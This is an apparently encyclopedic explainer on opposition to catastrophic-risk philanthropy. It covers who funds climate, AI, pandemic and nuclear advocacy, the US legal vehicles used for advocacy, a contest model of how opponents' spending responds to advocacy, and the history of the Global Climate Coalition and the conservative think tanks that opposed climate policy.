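# Backlash against catastrophic-risk philanthropy and advocacy

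## Who funds catastrophic-risk advocacy, and what counts as backlash

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce the chance of very large disasters, such as severe climate change, pandemics, nuclear war or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the money pays for science and engineering, and some pays for advocacy, which aims to change policy or opinion through think-tank reports, lobbying, public campaigns and election advertising. Opponents of this advocacy include fossil-fuel companies, AI companies and their investors, conservatives who distrust regulation, and researchers who think that talk of future AI catastrophe distracts from harm that AI systems already cause. Political scientists use the term "counter-mobilization" when opponents organise and raise money against a cause that has begun to press its demands. Journalists and campaigners tend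 to use "backlash" for almost any hostile reaction.

Using "backlash" loosely obscures a practical question for donors. If a campaign for a law leads opponents to spend money they would otherwise have kept, that spending cancels some, and possibly all, of the campaign's effect. Whether this happens depends on who funds the campaign, what they fund, and which part of the opposition is a response to them.

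### The funders and what they buy

Climate is by far the largest field. Foundations and individuals gave an estimated $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion worldwide in 2024 to climate mitigation (cutting greenhouse-gas emissions), according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). The range is wide because of uncertainty about individual giving. Foundations alone gave $6 billion, a figure that ClimateWorks' head, Helen Mountford, cites in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. Clean electricity was the best-funded sector, at $840 million, and Menon and Dooley (2026) add in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that over 70% of the foundation money directed to a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Large climate funders include the Bezos Earth Fund, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and Open Philanthropy.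 All three also fund ClimateWorks, which compiles the giving estimates (Beasley 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*).

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, dominates AI-risk funding. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have supplied most of the money it gives away. In 2025 it also directed more than $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that is the source of much AI-risk funding. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2025, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) forecasts more than $1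 billion for 2026.

Other AI funders are smaller but growing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give such money, lists these expected sums for 2026:

- $350 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors;
- $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI;
- $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit;
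- $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Its compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses, and the Longview figure is half a year's growth doubled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are firmer. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of that to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Tallinn is unusually open about wanting laws, and his stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability rules and off-switches.

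Most of the very large AI grants fund technical work. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will study alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), and recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Grants for policy work are much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* grant list includes $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Global Shield received $2.3 million under the title "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy", about one-seventieth of the Resolution grant. Some grants are never listed publicly, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact share that goes to advocacy.

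The same grantmaker is a leading private funder of work on pandemics. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and have passed $150 million so far in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* list includes grants for both research and policy work. The University of Pretoria received about $750,000 to study far-UVC, a kind of germ-killing light. SecureBio received $3.4 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches genetic material for signs of new pathogens. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel that recommends policy to the US government, received $4.6 million.

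Nuclear risk receives far less private money than climate. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private giving at about $47 million a year, using data from 2014 to 2020. About $15 million of this came from the MacArthur Foundation, which made its last grants in the field in 2022 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges*). Even the low end of the climate range is about 250 times the nuclear total. Carnegie Corporation of New York now describes itself as the largest remaining nuclear funder (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). It leads a consortium that began in April 2025 with $10.2 million for two years (Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). The consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*).

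Nuclear funders mostly fund research, unofficial talks between rival powers and training for future officials. Public campaigning is a lower priority. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) lists standalone awareness and general advocacy campaigns among the work the consortium does not typically prioritise, unless they have a clear path to influencing decisions. The consortium does invite proposals to educate legislators quickly if applicants tie the work to a particular decision.

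None of these four totals separates advocacy from other spending. Comparing $1 billion of AI grants with an opponent's election budget mostly means comparing researchers' salaries and computing time with television advertisements.

### What the law allows each kind of money to do

None of the grants above pays for a candidate's election, and US law bars charities from spending grants that way. A donor who wants to fund a study, a lobbying campaign and an election advertisement will normally need three kinds of organisation, and may hold the money in another kind of account until it is spent.

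| Vehicle | What it may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code | Research, education and limited lobbying; nothing for or against a candidate. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. | A public annual return that lists its grants. A private foundation, which usually has one donor or family behind it, must also name its donors; other charities need not. |
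| Advocacy nonprofit, under section 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying for its mission, and election work so long as that is not its main activity. Donors get no deduction. | A public annual return without donors' names. It reports election spending to the Federal Election Commission, but names donors there only in narrow cases. |
| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. | Regular reports to the Federal Election Commission on its spending and on donors who give more than $200 in a year. |
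| Donor-advised fund, an account at a charity | Hold money that the donor has already deducted, then pay it out when the donor recommends a grant, in practice nearly always to other charities. | The host charity publishes its grants, but need not say which account-holder recommended them. |

A charity that chooses the tax code's fixed spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however big it is. Private foundations avoid lobbying because they pay a penalty tax on money they spend on it, but they may give general support to charities that lobby. A study that sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves does not count as lobbying, even if its conclusion favours a bill. These rules probably explain much of why foundations interested in policy fund think tanks and fellowships.

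A donor can also give to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC's report will list the nonprofit, and the original donor may never appear. Reporters call this dark money. Super PACs also do not have to report gifts from the last weeks before a general election until after the vote, so those donors can stay hidden until then.

These rules affect who can become a target, because opponents can attack by name only the donors they can identify. A foundation that publishes the date and amount of every grant gives its critics most of the information they need, while someone who fights that foundation through a 501(c)(4) leaves a much smaller public record. The record may well make one side look richer or better organised than it is.

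### Three things that people call backlash

Some opposition would exist whether or not foundations funded advocacy. A coal producer loses money under a carbon price, so it will fight one proposed by legislators or trade unions even if no foundation is involved. This opposition makes advocates' work harder, and a sensible donor takes it into account, but it does not grow because the donor spends more.

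Other opposition is a reaction to the policy itself. People who live near a planned wind farm may object to the noise, the view or the effect on house prices. They often start objecting when a developer applies for a permit, which may be years after the passage of the law that made the project profitable, and most of them have probably never heard of the foundations that supported that law. Their resistance can stop construction and lose a government votes, so it is a reason to think less of a policy or to design it differently. But the law would have met the same resistance if it had passed without the foundations' support. Resistance to an enacted policy therefore lowers the value of passing it, but gives a donor no evidence about whether more advocacy makes passage more likely.

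Backlash in the strict sense is opposition that would have been weaker or absent without the advocacy. Examples include a company that opens a Washington office because it sees a new coalition as a threat, and a politician who had no view on a subject until a billionaire's advocacy prompted them to oppose it. Calling opposition backlash in this sense is a causal claim and requires evidence.

Only this kind of backlash lowers the return on advocacy. Suppose a foundation pays another $1 million towards a campaign for a bill. The gross return is how much the money would raise the bill's chance of success if opponents did not react. The net return is the rise that remains after they react. The opponents' response function is how much they spend at each level of advocacy spending. If they ignore the extra million, the two returns are equal. If they respond by spending more themselves, the net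 return is smaller, and if they respond strongly enough, it falls below zero and the grant makes the bill less likely to pass. The central question about visible advocacy is where it usually falls between these cases.

Standing opposition is harder to separate from backlash than the example of the coal producer suggests. The producer's interest is constant, but companies rarely pay to defeat bills that have no chance. When a bill becomes serious, an industry that would always have opposed it starts spending money that it would not have spent if the advocates had failed. Under the definition above, that money is backlash to the extent that the advocates made the bill serious. The backlash may still be worth accepting, since a campaign that nobody opposes may be one that nobody expects to win. Hostility to the donors themselves, whether to their wealth, ideas or methods, is different because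 a donor might have avoided some of it by acting otherwise.

### Signs to look for

Nobody can observe what opponents would have done without the advocacy. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish the types of opposition, but each can mislead.

Opposition groups that were already spending before the advocates arrived can't have been created in response to them, though they may have grown in response. If a group started later, that is only weak evidence that it formed in response to the advocates, because both sides may be reacting to something else, such as a new technology or an election that changed which bills can pass.

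The target that opponents name also helps distinguish backlash against advocacy from opposition to a bill. If their advertisements and letters attack the bill's compliance costs, they object to the bill itself, or at least think that argument will persuade. If they name a foundation, donor or movement, they may be reacting to the advocacy, but a group that would have fought the bill anyway also has reason to blame a rich donor. Better evidence of backlash is a person or organization that had shown no interest in the subject before complaining about the funders.

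Backlash also depends on what opponents stood to lose from the policy itself, however the advocates behaved. A company facing a new tax or a ban on its product needs no provocation from a philanthropist to oppose it. When a policy puts little of an opponent's money or power at risk, the advocates' conduct becomes a more plausible explanation for the hostility. Ideology complicates this inference, because someone who believes government should regulate less can strongly and sincerely object to a bill that would cost them nothing.

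The last thing to look at is how much the opponents spent relative to the advocates. If opposition spending rises and falls with advocacy spending, it looks like a reaction to it. Opponents who spend many times more than the advocates may be responding more to the revenue at stake, though a large industry can also overreact to a small threat. The comparison also matters because opposition that is wholly a reaction to the advocates barely affects the net return if it amounts to only a few thousand dollars. This is the easiest of the four comparisons to get wrong, because the totals that funders publish include laboratories and fellowships as well as campaigns, and opponents who work through 501(c)(4) groups may publish little about where their money came from. A fair ratio counts only advocacy spending on both sides, over the same months and on the same bill.

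## How an opponent's response changes the return on a dollar of advocacy

Economists model fights of this kind as contests, in which each side spends money it cannot get back, and spending more makes winning likelier but not certain. The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard version in 1980, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies it to election advertising, lawsuits and lobbying over a law. The model is crude but can be solved by hand, and its result is less discouraging for advocates than most talk of backlash would suggest. In the model, an ordinary, self-interested opponent's response cancels up to about half of what the next dollar would have bought. The return falls below zero only if something else happens, such as opponents organising for the first time.

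### The basic contest

Advocates spend x on a bill and opponents spend y against it. The bill passes with probability

x / (x + y)

so a side with a quarter of the money has a quarter of the chances. Corchón also reads the fraction as a compromise, in which case 20% means that advocates get a fifth of what they asked for.

Let V be the amount, in dollars, that opponents would lose if the bill passed. Their expected loss is V times the bill's chance, and they pay y on top of that. One more opposing dollar lowers the bill's chance by x/(x + y)², which saves them Vx/(x + y)². They keep spending while the saving is more than a dollar and stop when it is exactly a dollar:

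Vx / (x + y)² = 1, so x + y = √(Vx), and y = √(Vx) − x

This is the opponents' response function. (If advocates spend more than V, opponents spend nothing.) Total spending is √(Vx), so the bill's chance after opponents have reacted is x/√(Vx), or

√(x/V)

The chance grows with the square root of the budget, and advocates who want to double it must spend four times as much.

Opponents spend more in response to advocates' spending only up to a point. The slope of their response is ½√(V/x) − 1, where x is what advocates spend and V is what winning is worth to the opponents, so it is positive only while x is below V/4. At x = V/4 opponents also spend V/4, and the bill has an even chance. Beyond that point they cut back, because another dollar would improve their odds too little to be worth spending. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy,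 2005) gives the general rule for pressure groups contesting a piece of legislation, which is that a group spends more when its rival does while it is ahead, spends most when the two sides are level, and cuts back once it is behind.

The gross return on a small extra sum is y/(x + y)², which works out as (1 − p)/√(Vx), where p is the bill's current chance. The net return is the slope of √(x/V), which is 1/(2√(Vx)). Dividing net by gross leaves

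1 / (2(1 − p))

When a bill has almost no chance of passing, opponents' response halves the return on the next dollar of advocacy. At an even chance, the return is unchanged, because opponents' spending is at its peak and they neither add money nor withdraw it. When the bill is already likely to pass, the response raises the return, because the extra advocacy leads opponents to spend less. The response therefore cuts the return by at most half and never makes it negative.

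Suppose that opponents have $400 million at stake. All sums below are in millions of dollars.

| Advocates spend | Opponents spend | Bill's chance | Gross return, points per extra $1 million | Net return, points per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 10% | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 64 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 84 | 30% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 225 | 75 | 75% | 0.08 | 0.17 |

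Advocates who increase their spending from 4 to 16 double the bill's chance, from 10% to 20%. If opponents had stayed at 36, the chance would have risen to 31%. The opponents' response therefore cuts the gain from 21 points to 10, a loss of slightly more than half. The limit of one half applies to small increases in spending. A large increase can lose more because it gives opponents more to react to.

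Advocates can also reach the same 20% chance without spending more, by narrowing the bill. The chance depends only on the ratio of x to V, so if advocates keep their budget at 4 and narrow the bill until opponents stand to lose 100 instead of 400, opponents spend 16 and the chance is again 20%. Quartering the opponents' loss raises the chance as much as quadrupling the budget, but the advocates end up with a smaller law. Peltzman makes the related point in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* that the costs of using the political process limit how much the winners of regulatory fights gain.

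Waste in a bill has the opposite effect. Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled groups competing over taxes and subsidies. The outcome depends partly on deadweight cost, the value that a tax or subsidy destroys beyond what it transfers. When deadweight cost rises, taxpayers push harder and subsidised groups push less. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, point out that Becker's "influence function", which turns pressure into results, resembles Tullock's success formula, so his point carries over fairly directly to Tullock's model. A law that costs an industry far more than it gives anybody else raises V and attracts more opposing money.

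### Choosing a budget when opponents will react

Now suppose the advocates also choose their budget, that passing the bill is worth $100 million to them, and that both sides choose at the same time. Each side's spending is then the best response to the other's only if the advocates spend $16 million and the opponents spend $64 million.

If the advocates instead commit publicly to a budget first, they do best to spend only $6.25 million. Opponents respond with about $44 million, and the bill's chance falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the advocates' expected gain after costs rises from $4 million to $6.25 million. A small budget provokes less opposition spending, and for the weaker side the money saved is worth more than the lost chance of winning. If the win were worth $600 million to the advocates, they would do better to raise their budget when moving first, from the $144 million they would spend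 if both sides chose at once to $225 million. Opponents would then cut their spending from $96 million to $75 million, and the bill's chance would rise from 60% to 75%.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found this pattern for unevenly matched rivals in general. A favourite who can commit in advance spends more than it otherwise would, and an underdog spends less. Baik and Shogren (2008), in a comment of the same title, define the favourite as the side whose chance of winning exceeds one half when neither has committed. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that two equal sides gain nothing from commitment. This fits the table, where a small change by one side barely changes the other's best choice when advocates and opponents both spend 100.

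*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested this theory in a laboratory and found behaviour only "partially consistent" with it. Favourites who moved first overcommitted, and underdogs often chose the best response to what they saw. Together, the two sides spent significantly more than in the version without commitment. The subjects knew the prize and the rules exactly, whereas lobbyists do not.

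Committing to a budget in advance helps advocates only if opponents observe it. When Morgan and Várdy add a cost for finding out what the first side has spent, the benefit of moving first disappears, however small the cost. Opponents can work out what a sensible advocate would spend, so they don't pay to check, and advocates who know this choose the same budget they would have chosen without moving first. In the example, opponents would assume 16 and spend 64 even if the advocates had planned to spend less. The model is probably too simple for real politics, where lobbying disclosures are easy to read and rivals do read them. But it suggests that keeping a budget quiet gives little protection against opponents who expect the spending.

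### When opponents have to get organised first

In the basic contest model, opponents respond to the first dollar of advocacy. Real opponents may have no staff, no committee and no agreement on who pays, and they may decide that a small campaign is not worth opposing. Bills also fail for lack of time or interest, even when nobody spends money against them.

Two additions capture this. The first is inertia, s, which counts against the bill like opposing money that nobody has to pay. The chance becomes x/(x + y + s). The second is a fixed cost F that opponents must pay once before they can spend anything else. If they do pay it, they then spend y = √(Vx) − x − s, and the bill's chance is √(x/V), exactly as before. They will pay it if

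y² / (x + s) > F

where the left-hand side is what they save by fighting, before the cost of organising.

With V still at 400, s at 20 and F at 30, if advocates spend 8 and nobody opposes them, the bill's chance of passing is 8/28, or 29%, and opponents expect to lose 114. Organising would cut the chance to 14% and the opponents' expected loss to 57, but they would also pay 30 to organise and about 29 to campaign. The total would be slightly above 115, so they stay out.

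If advocates spend $9 million, staying out costs opponents $124 million, while fighting costs them $121 million: $60 million in expected losses, $31 million in campaign spending and $30 million in organising. Opponents therefore organise, and the bill's chance of passing falls to 15%, from 29% when advocates spent $8 million. Further spending then raises the chance again, but advocates must spend about $33 million to get back to 29%. Any budget between about $8.2 million, the threshold at which opponents organise, and $33 million does worse than $8 million.

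These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real campaign. If organising costs opponents 10, they enter once advocates spend about 3.9, and they would never enter if organising cost more than about 74. Without inertia, even the smallest campaign would win outright if unopposed, so opponents with 400 at stake would organise immediately.

There is a second, much higher threshold at about 159 in advocate spending, where opponents no longer find the fight worth the fixed cost and withdraw, and the bill's chance jumps from 63% to 89%. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes a similar all-or-nothing response among contestants with increasing returns, for whom each extra dollar is worth more than the last. Their share of the total effort shrinks as that total grows, then drops to zero past some point.

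Advocates rarely know where the lower threshold is. Suppose they are sure that spending $8 million is safe but unsure about $9 million. The extra million raises their chance of success from 29% to 31% if opponents stay out, but lowers it to 15% if opponents are drawn in. Even ignoring the cost of the extra million, spending it is worthwhile only if the probability of drawing them in is below about 15%. Where there are many potential opponents, the uncertainty would remain even if advocates knew everybody's costs. In the entry model of *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, not all would-be contestants can enter at a profit, so each enters with some probability, and the number who end up competing depends partly on chance.

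Opponents also fight for more of their combined stake when they organise. Suppose ten companies each stand to lose $40 million, or $400 million in total. If each decides separately what to give, it weighs only its own $40 million, and Corchón shows that every member of such a group will try to shift the cost on to the others. Against advocates who spend $4 million, the ten together spend under $9 million, and the bill has a 32% chance. If a trade association can make its members pay, they spend according to the full $400 million, which gives the $36 million in opposing money and the 10% chance from the first table. If a fifth million from the advocates prompts the companies to form that association, the bill's chance falls from 32% to 11%. For a donor this may be the most realistic version of the threshold, because a scattered industry that has never had to defend itself has the most organising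 left to do.

### Stronger opponents, longer fights and damaged credibility

Some opponents get more for each dollar than advocates do. Their lobbyists may already know the legislators, or they may need only to block a bill while advocates have to get it through every stage. If an opposing dollar counts for a times as much as an advocate's dollar, the bill's chance is x/(x + ay), and after opponents have responded it is

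√(x/(aV))

This has the same effect as multiplying the opponents' stake by *a*. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) uses an equivalent model of the contest, in which each player has its own value of winning and its own cost per unit of effort.

If opponents are four times as effective as advocates (a = 4) and V = 400, advocates who spend 4 have a 5% chance of success, compared with 10% if the two sides were equally effective, and opponents spend 19 instead of 36. To reach a 20% chance, advocates must spend 64 instead of 16. Opponents' budgets are therefore a poor guide to their strength, because the more effective opponents here spend less and win more often. Greater effectiveness alone cannot make the return on advocacy negative, since the chance of success, √(x/(aV)), rises with advocates' spending x whatever a is. But it does lower the level of advocacy spending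 at which opponents organise. With the same inertia and fixed cost, opponents who are four times as effective stay out when advocates spend 3, which leaves the bill a 13% chance, and enter when advocates spend 4, which reduces the chance to 5%.

A group that has organised against one bill may still be there to oppose the next. Walker (1983), in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, describes David Truman's older theory that groups form when economic or political change disturbs people's lives and makes them aware of shared interests. Walker adds that every organisation must also find a way of obtaining resources, and one that has found it has little reason to close when the bill dies. Suppose there are two bills in successive years, each like the example above. Advocates who spend $8 million on each, without prompting opponents to organise, have a 29% chance each time.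 If they spend $9 million on the first, their chance that year is 15%. When they return to $8 million for the second, they face opponents who no longer need to pay to organise, and their chance is 14%. The extra $1 million lowers the chance of success by about as much in the second year as in the first, and the loss could recur for as long as the group survives.

Opponents who expect several fights will organise at a lower level of advocacy spending, because they can spread the fixed cost of organising over all of them. If they expect two such bills with equal advocacy budgets, they organise when spending reaches about 4.9 per bill, instead of 8.2 for a single bill. A donor who announces a ten-year programme may therefore face organised opposition at a level of spending that would not have provoked it in a single campaign.

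Advocacy can also reduce its own value. Legislators who discover that one donor paid for a think tank's reports, a fellowship in a senator's office and a television campaign may discount all of them. Let b be the value of an advocate's dollar, starting at 1. After opponents respond, the bill's chance is √(bx/V). If advocates raise x from 4 to 16 and b falls to one half, the chance rises from 10% to 14% instead of 20%. If b falls below one quarter, the chance drops below 10% and the new spending does harm. This is a demanding condition, because credibility must fall by a larger factor than spending rises. The loss of credibility must also extend to earlier work. If people discount only the new television campaign and still trust the old reports, the campaign can at worst have no effect.

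The same arithmetic applies when advocacy makes opponents think they have more to lose. A company may regard one bill as a nuisance, then conclude from the size of the campaign that the donors mean to regulate its whole business. If quadrupling the budget makes opponents think they have more than four times as much to lose, the bill becomes less likely to pass. In the basic contest, opponents respond only to the bill's higher chance of passing, but here the campaign also makes them more eager to defeat it.

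### What the model leaves out

The comforting result about the next dollar depends on the assumed ratio x/(x + y), though some of the response function's shape is robust. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, finds the same rise and fall across a large family of contests in which luck affects performance, provided that both sides have access to the same methods. When their methods differ, the favourite may no longer respond to extra spending with more of its own. An industry with its own lobbyists and a foundation that funds research quite plausibly have different methods.

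Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* considers a more damaging alternative, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two budgets through an S-shaped logistic curve. Opponents who are ahead then do best to keep the gap constant. If advocates add a million, opponents add a million, the bill's chance doesn't move, and the net return is zero until the advocates have spent so much that opponents give up. Corchón objects that under such a formula the odds depend on the unit of measurement, so the same two budgets give different odds in cents than in dollars. The formula also gives a $10 million gap the same effect between two enormous campaigns as between two tiny ones, which is odd. Economists can try to estimate the true curve only where they have both spending records and some measure of a bill's chances, as they do for the US climate bill of 2009.

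V is also hard to interpret. If it were everything opponents stood to lose, an industry facing a $40 billion loss from a law would spend up to $10 billion fighting it, and nothing like that happens. Tullock himself noticed that spending on political influence in the United States looked far too small for the benefits at stake. Hillman and Ursprung review and largely accept his explanations, which are that politicians in a democracy cannot openly hand out large favours and that interest groups have members who leave the paying to others. V is therefore probably a small and variable part of what opponents stand to lose, and it can't be inferred from an estimate of a bill's compliance costs. For opponents who object on principle, V is whatever they would pay to see the bill fail.

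Direct evidence that one side's pressure changes the other's is limited. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested Becker's version of the theory on additions to the US endangered species list. Interest groups responded to the costs and benefits of a listing, but the results did not support the idea that pressure from one group changes pressure from its rivals. People may not react as the model assumes. The two sides may also have been fairly evenly matched, which would put them near the top of their response curves, where they hardly react to small changes in each other's pressure.

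The model also assumes only two sides, each able to spend freely. If opponents have a fixed budget, they can't respond once it runs out, and each further dollar of advocacy earns its full gross return. The formula doesn't separate a donor's own money from money that its campaign attracts, either. If a first grant of 4 leads other supporters to add 12, the bill's chance rises from 10% to 20% even after opponents respond, and the donor has paid only a quarter of the advocacy spending.

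## How opposition to climate policy was organised and paid for

American companies began to organise against climate policy in 1989. The year before, the NASA scientist James Hansen had told Congress that global warming was under way, and governments had created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. Sociologists call what followed a countermovement, meaning a lasting network of organisations that oppose another movement's aims. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, count companies, trade associations, conservative think tanks, foundations, lobby groups and public relations firms among its members. They warn against treating these organisations as one body, because the members have different goals and timetables. Companies paid into coalitions while a treaty or bill threatened them, whereas a small set of foundations supported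 the same think tanks year after year.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition was the first and largest American coalition against climate policy. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs its history from tax returns, congressional testimony, archives and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers set it up in June 1989 as an informal committee of 16 organisations that met monthly. Industry thought Hansen's testimony alarmist. Chemical companies had recently had to accept mandatory cuts in ozone-destroying substances under the Montreal Protocol, and the coalition's founders wanted to prevent similar cuts in carbon emissions. The committee had 43 members by July 1989 and 79 two years later. It became a separate nonprofit in October 1991 because the United Nations admitted only recognised nonprofits to its 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro.

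Electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies together supplied 45% of members on average, and oil and gas organisations about 15%. Oil companies never made up most of the membership, but the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, represented all the major ones from the beginning.

The manufacturers' association paid the coalition's bills until 1994. After that the coalition relied on membership dues, which in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. Its income rose from just over $400,000 that year to a peak of $1.7 million in 1997, and its recorded spending over its lifetime was $8.3 million. That is very little for an alliance of so many large companies, though it excludes whatever members spent under their own names.

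Brulle sorts the coalition's work into four activities: disputing climate science, publishing economic studies, running public relations campaigns and lobbying. In its first economic study, in July 1989, the coalition claimed that a proposed 20% cut in carbon emissions would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote many of the later studies, has since said they deliberately did not examine the full costs of failing to act. For public relations the coalition hired E. Bruce Harrison, who had devised the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Its lobbyists followed the climate negotiations from country to country, and 25 of them went to Berlin in 1995.

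Disputing the science eventually hurt the coalition. In December 1995 its own scientists told it in an internal memo that nearly all the contrarians' scientific arguments were false. That month the IPCC concluded that humans had a discernible influence on the climate. The coalition then joined a public attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter behind that conclusion, whom critics accused of deleting references to uncertainty. The IPCC's chairman defended Santer, governments endorsed the report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October. Over the next few years, shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action against the coalition pushed most of the big oil and car companies to leave too.

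Arguments about cost and fairness worked better. The coalition's chief executive said that it met members of Congress every week in 1997. In July of that year the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. In September the coalition and several trade associations formed the Global Climate Information Project, which launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. The advertisements warned of higher petrol prices. The campaign's budget was larger than the coalition's total recorded spending.

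The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate for ratification, and President Bush withdrew from it in March 2001. Talking points for a meeting that June between administration staff and the coalition's representatives stated that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. But officials have reason to flatter allies, and other claims for the coalition's influence come from its own reports and from Harrison's promotional material. A group with an income under $2 million is also unlikely to have caused the Senate's 95–0 vote. Most senators presumably had other reasons to dislike a treaty that would bind the United States and exempt China. Brulle lists many other influences on climate policy, and his firmest claim is that the government took no successful action to limit US emissions while the coalition existed.

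The coalition's decline is better evidence about how opponents decide what to spend. After Kyoto it tried and failed to raise money for another large campaign. Most member companies thought the Byrd–Hagel vote and a Republican Senate had already made ratification impossible, and a former official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there for it". This fits the contest model, in which opponents who are well ahead spend less when the other side's chances fall. The coalition reorganised in March 2000 to include only trade associations, and announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

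### The coalitions that came after

Other coalitions continued to oppose climate policy. The Climate Social Science Network (2021), a group of academics who study opposition to climate action, describes companies forming a series of alliances with upbeat names to coordinate their lobbying. Brulle names the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity and the Alliance for Energy and Economic Growth among those that copied the Global Climate Coalition's methods.

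Brulle also studied the membership of twelve such coalitions between 1989 and 2015. According to Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It's Not Just Oil…*, over 2,000 organisations belonged to at least one, and a core of 179 belonged to several. Electric utilities, coal companies and railroads were the largest sectors, followed by conservative political organisations. Influential core members included Peabody Energy, the Association of American Railroads, Southern Company and the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers were less central, even though the latter had started the first coalition.

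Membership is an imperfect measure of opposition. A company may join a coalition to monitor its rivals, and a list of members doesn't show who paid or how much. But the pattern makes economic sense because railroads earn money by hauling coal and utilities by burning it. Both stood to lose from a carbon limit whether or not any foundation supported one. A standing coalition with fixed dues also settled who would pay to oppose it.

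### Think tanks and the foundations behind them

Conservative think tanks took up climate change in the 1990s and continued after the Global Climate Coalition stopped. Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, date the wider countermovement from 1992, three years later than Brulle does. In their account, the Rio conference made the environment a global issue just as activists on the far right were looking for a new agenda after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two dates are compatible if industry organised first and ideological opponents joined later.

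Think tanks supplied much of the written case against climate policy, as they had for the wider opposition to environmentalism. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites a count of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism between 1972 and 2005, of which 130 had links to conservative think tanks. Jacques and Dunlap describe an early analysis of 224 documents on warming that 14 think tanks published between 1990 and 1997. The think tanks argued that the evidence for warming was weak, that warming would be beneficial, and that policies to stop it would do more harm than good.

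*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, by Coan and colleagues, covers far more text than earlier studies, with about 255,000 documents from 20 think tanks and 33 blogs between 1998 and 2020. Think tanks increasingly argued that climate solutions would not work, while the blogs kept disputing the science. An older study of 19 think tanks had found that their output rose steeply from 1998 to 2013 and responded to events such as pending climate legislation. This resembles the way companies funded the Global Climate Coalition. The think tanks had steadier funding, so they may have moved staff time to climate when a bill came up without raising more money.

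The sociologist Justin Farrell studied whether corporate money influenced what these groups wrote. Farrell (2015) mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations that had been sceptical of climate change. For a related study, he collected every text on the subject that the organisations had produced from 1993 to 2013, 40,785 documents containing more than 39 million words. He sorted them into 30 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have written texts meant to polarise the debate, and their mix of topics changed over time differently from that of organisations without it.

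Farrell also measured how closely the organisations' language matched that of newspapers, presidential statements and Congress. His score is close to 1 when two texts use similar language and close to 0 when they have little in common. According to Jacques and Dunlap's summary, newspapers and presidential statements matched the organisations' language more closely than Congress did.

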